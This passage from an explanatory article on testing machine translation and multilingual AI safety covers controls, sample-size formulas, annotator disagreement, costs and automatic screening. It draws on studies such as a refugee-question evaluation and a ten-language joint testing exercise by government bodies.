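where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If translation adds 1 to the difficulty, it falls to 27%.

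The order of the problems from easiest to hardest varied between languages, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same place in every language, while others moved across almost the whole range. Dhar and colleagues used the steadiest problems as anchors to put the languages on a common scale, then looked for problems that were still unusually hard or easy in one language.

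The agency could do the same with its questions, but adding a third group of readers would be simpler. This group would read a professional's English translation of the complaint and answer the same English questions. If 90% of them know that the nurse refused, compared with 60% of those who read the machine's version, the wording of the question can't explain the difference.

### Four controls

The test has four controls. The first is the professional translation, which the bilingual speakers should mark exactly as they mark the machine's. The second is a set of French complaints, for comparison with a well-resourced language. The third is a repeat run of the same Hausa texts, which shows how much the model's output varies by chance. The fourth is a task entirely in English, such as rewording English complaints without changing their meaning.

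The October 2026 *Lost in Translation* used an English-only control of this kind. It reworded the English test items in four ways, three of them by round-trip translation, and measured how much the bias scores changed. It counted a difference between languages as real only if the difference was larger than that change.

Suppose the agency gets these results:

| Task | Texts with a serious error |
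|---|---|
| Hausa to English, machine | 20% |
| Hausa to English, machine, second run | 18% |
| Hausa to English, professional | 8% |
| French to English, machine | 10% |
| French to English, professional | 6% |
| English reworded in English, machine | 4% |

The machine's error rate is ten percentage points higher in Hausa than in French. The professionals' rate is two points higher, perhaps because Hausa is harder to translate into English or because good translators are harder to find. The model accounts for the other eight points or so. The second run had nearly the same error rate, but the agency should also check whether the errors were in the same texts. If most were in different texts, staff could catch some errors by running every complaint twice and comparing the results.

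### How many texts a test needs

For two languages with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of texts needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a test of two equally good languages would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 10% and 20%,

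*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

so the agency needs about 200 texts per language. With only 50, its chance of detecting the difference would be about 29%. Telling 10% from 15% would take about 680.

The agency will need more texts, about 300, if the bilingual speakers notice only 70% of serious errors in both languages, because they will then record rates of 7% and 14%. If it compares ten languages with French and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, it will need about 330 texts in each language.

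The texts also need to be independent. Ten complaints from each of 20 patients make 200 texts, but complaints from the same patient tend to resemble each other. To correct for this, statisticians divide the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of texts per person and *r* is the correlation between texts from the same person. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 200 complaints carry about as much information as 105 independent ones.

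Even 200 independent texts would be too few to show whether the model is responsible for the extra errors in Hausa. The eight-point figure combines four error rates, each with its own uncertainty. If the four sets of results are independent, its margin of error is about 8.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Detecting an eight-point difference with 80% power would take about 470 texts in each set, although using the same sources for the machine and the professional should reduce this somewhat.

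Testing whether translations shift meaning in one direction can take even more texts, because only the texts that changed count. If 40 of 200 translations became milder or stronger, at least 27 of those 40 would have to shift the same way for the result to be statistically significant.

### Refugees' questions in four languages

Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) is the public dataset behind the 655 evaluations by Respond Crisis Translation's linguists. It has 120 expert-written prompts about migration and asylum. The linguists, all native speakers, compared the Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani answers with the English ones. They rated six qualities, including factual accuracy, tone and empathy, and safety and privacy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, rated the same answers.

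According to Respond Crisis Translation, the linguists flagged a difference in tone or empathy in 241 cases, and the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged one in 159. The totals don't show how many cases both flagged. The linguists often answered "unsure" when rating fairness, while the judge never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the three models under test, so it may have favored its own answers.

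An average can hide differences between languages, such as those in the answers to one prompt from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies and urged the person to get medical care, but every evaluated answer in the other languages listed the remedies.

The factual accuracy ratings are weaker evidence because the linguists didn't always look up laws and organizations online, and the judge had no access to search. The dataset also has no answers written by human advisers, so it can't show how much a competent person's advice would vary between languages.

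Spread evenly, 655 evaluations would give about 164 per language, or about 55 for each model in each language. With the three models combined, 164 evaluations would be nearly enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. For a single model, the chance of detecting it would be about one in three.

### Ten languages and nine government bodies

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The testers sent two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, harmful requests and some harmless ones in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. This required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. People and an LLM judge decided whether each answer was acceptable.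 Like the humanitarian dataset, the exercise tested answers to questions, but a test of translations would face many of the same problems.

Human raters rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers as acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The judge disagreed with the human raters in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the figure was 5% or less.

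Japanese has plenty of text, so scarce data can't explain the largest figure. Different people rated each language, often with little cross-checking, so a strict team in Japan could have produced the same result as a poor judge. Having all the teams rate one shared set of English answers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The Cantonese results show why the output language should be checked separately. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. The other answered 43% in Mandarin and 42% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. The acceptability rate alone would not reveal this problem, because an answer can be safe and still be in the wrong language.

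The exercise included three repeated runs in English and two in Japanese, and Vij and colleagues found them consistent enough to use a single run for the results. They recommend repeating the test in every language next time. Ideally, they say, people would rewrite the prompts for each culture instead of translating them.

### Disagreement within a community

Speakers of one language may disagree about what a text means or whether a translation is acceptable. Bengali has two everyday words for water, "jol" and "pani", and "pani" is more common among Muslims. Either word is accurate, but some readers will feel that the translation was written for someone else. Urdu newspapers often call a soldier who died in battle "shaheed", or "martyr". One reader may accept "killed" as a fair English translation, while another may think it removes the writer's respect for the dead.

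Dialect and place cause similar problems. In the joint exercise, Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about copying a T. S. Eliot poem that was already out of copyright in Canada. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, although people often write to chatbots informally. One person evaluated the Farsi answers, and the Farsi team recommends including speakers of Dari and Tajik, the related varieties spoken in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety test sets and found that 18 made no real allowance for dialects or for mixing languages.

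Averaging the ratings would hide such disagreements. Suppose 70 annotators from one region mark 10% of translations as seriously wrong and 30 from another region mark 40%. The combined rate is 19%, which describes neither group. The agency should publish both figures and have the two groups discuss a sample of the translations they disagree about. Some differences will turn out to be mistakes, but others will show that one translation can't serve both groups.

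Some disagreement between reviewers has nothing to do with community. In the joint exercise, the four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) had three people rate 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.67 between the two raters with training in linguistics, but 0.13 for the third, an untrained native speaker. The paper suggests that untrained raters interpret the rating scale differently.

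Practice on shared examples might have raised that figure. But leaving out untrained speakers would be a mistake, because most readers of a Kokborok leaflet are not linguists. Annotation in a less-resourced language also isn't necessarily unreliable. In a hate speech project that Mustafa and Wu describe, agreement was 0.63 for Bodo and 0.37 for English.

Researchers can unintentionally influence the result through their choice of annotators. The 110 people recruited for AraSafe, an Arabic test set, came from eight countries, but about two-thirds were from Egypt. The linguists in the humanitarian evaluation knew the asylum system well, but they came from an organization that campaigns for human translators. The Namibian project plans to rely on about 40 volunteers who already work with the assistant's developers. Readers need to know these facts about the annotators, although they don't make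 the ratings wrong.

The agency could ask several local organizations to nominate annotators, and publish the annotators' regions, dialects and training alongside the results. For a small language, it should report these details only in broad categories, because a village and an occupation may be enough to identify someone.

### What it costs to cover more languages

If marking one text takes 15 minutes, two people who each mark the same 200 texts need 100 hours in total. Translators for RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, earned $19 to $54 an hour. At those rates, the marking would cost $1,900 to $5,400 per language, or $190,000 to $540,000 for 100 languages. Professional translations and the reading test would cost extra.

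Machine-translating an existing test is far cheaper. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) translated 20 English test sets into Bengali for about $200 in total. Automatic checks confirmed that the files were complete and the answer keys intact, but they couldn't show whether the questions kept their meaning in Bengali.

Some savings don't reduce quality. Alastruey and colleagues found that translation companies that worked only from English charged more and delivered worse translations, and that translators were easier to find when they could work from French, Indonesian, Spanish or Swahili. In the Namibian plan, both translators work on the same 30 items, which gives an estimate of how much human translations vary without paying for all 600 twice. Using volunteers also lowers the bill, but only because community members do the work unpaid.

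### When automatic screening is enough

Most organizations can't pay people to check every text, but automatic checks are good at finding obvious failures. If a language identifier finds that half of a model's Cantonese answers are in English, the developer doesn't need a panel of speakers to know that the model isn't ready. A simple program can flag a dose or date that is missing from a translation. Passing these checks is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than failing them is of a problem, because a translation can keep every number and still change who refused to give the medicine.

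Screening can also show whether a new version of a model is better than the old one in the same language, provided speakers have confirmed that the score falls when errors are added. It can save staff time too. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translated complaints contain serious errors, and a screen catches 60 of them while wrongly flagging 90 of the other 900. Staff would check 150 translations instead of 1,000, but 40 serious errors would remain among the 850 they didn't check.

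A 4.7% error rate may be acceptable to someone choosing which news stories to read in full, but not for asylum statements or prescriptions, where a bilingual person needs to check every text. For uses in between, staff should also check a random sample of the unflagged translations. If they read 100 and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%.

Evaluators often give higher scores in languages with less text, so it helps to set a separate passing score for each language. This depends on identifying the language correctly, which is harder when people mix languages, as many do. When Zhou and colleagues surrounded Hindi text with English, a standard identifier labeled 44% of the mixed texts as English. The screen then applied the lower English passing score to them, and the share it accepted rose from 50% to 75%. If patients mix Hausa and English in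 their complaints, the agency should send those texts directly to a bilingual member of staff.
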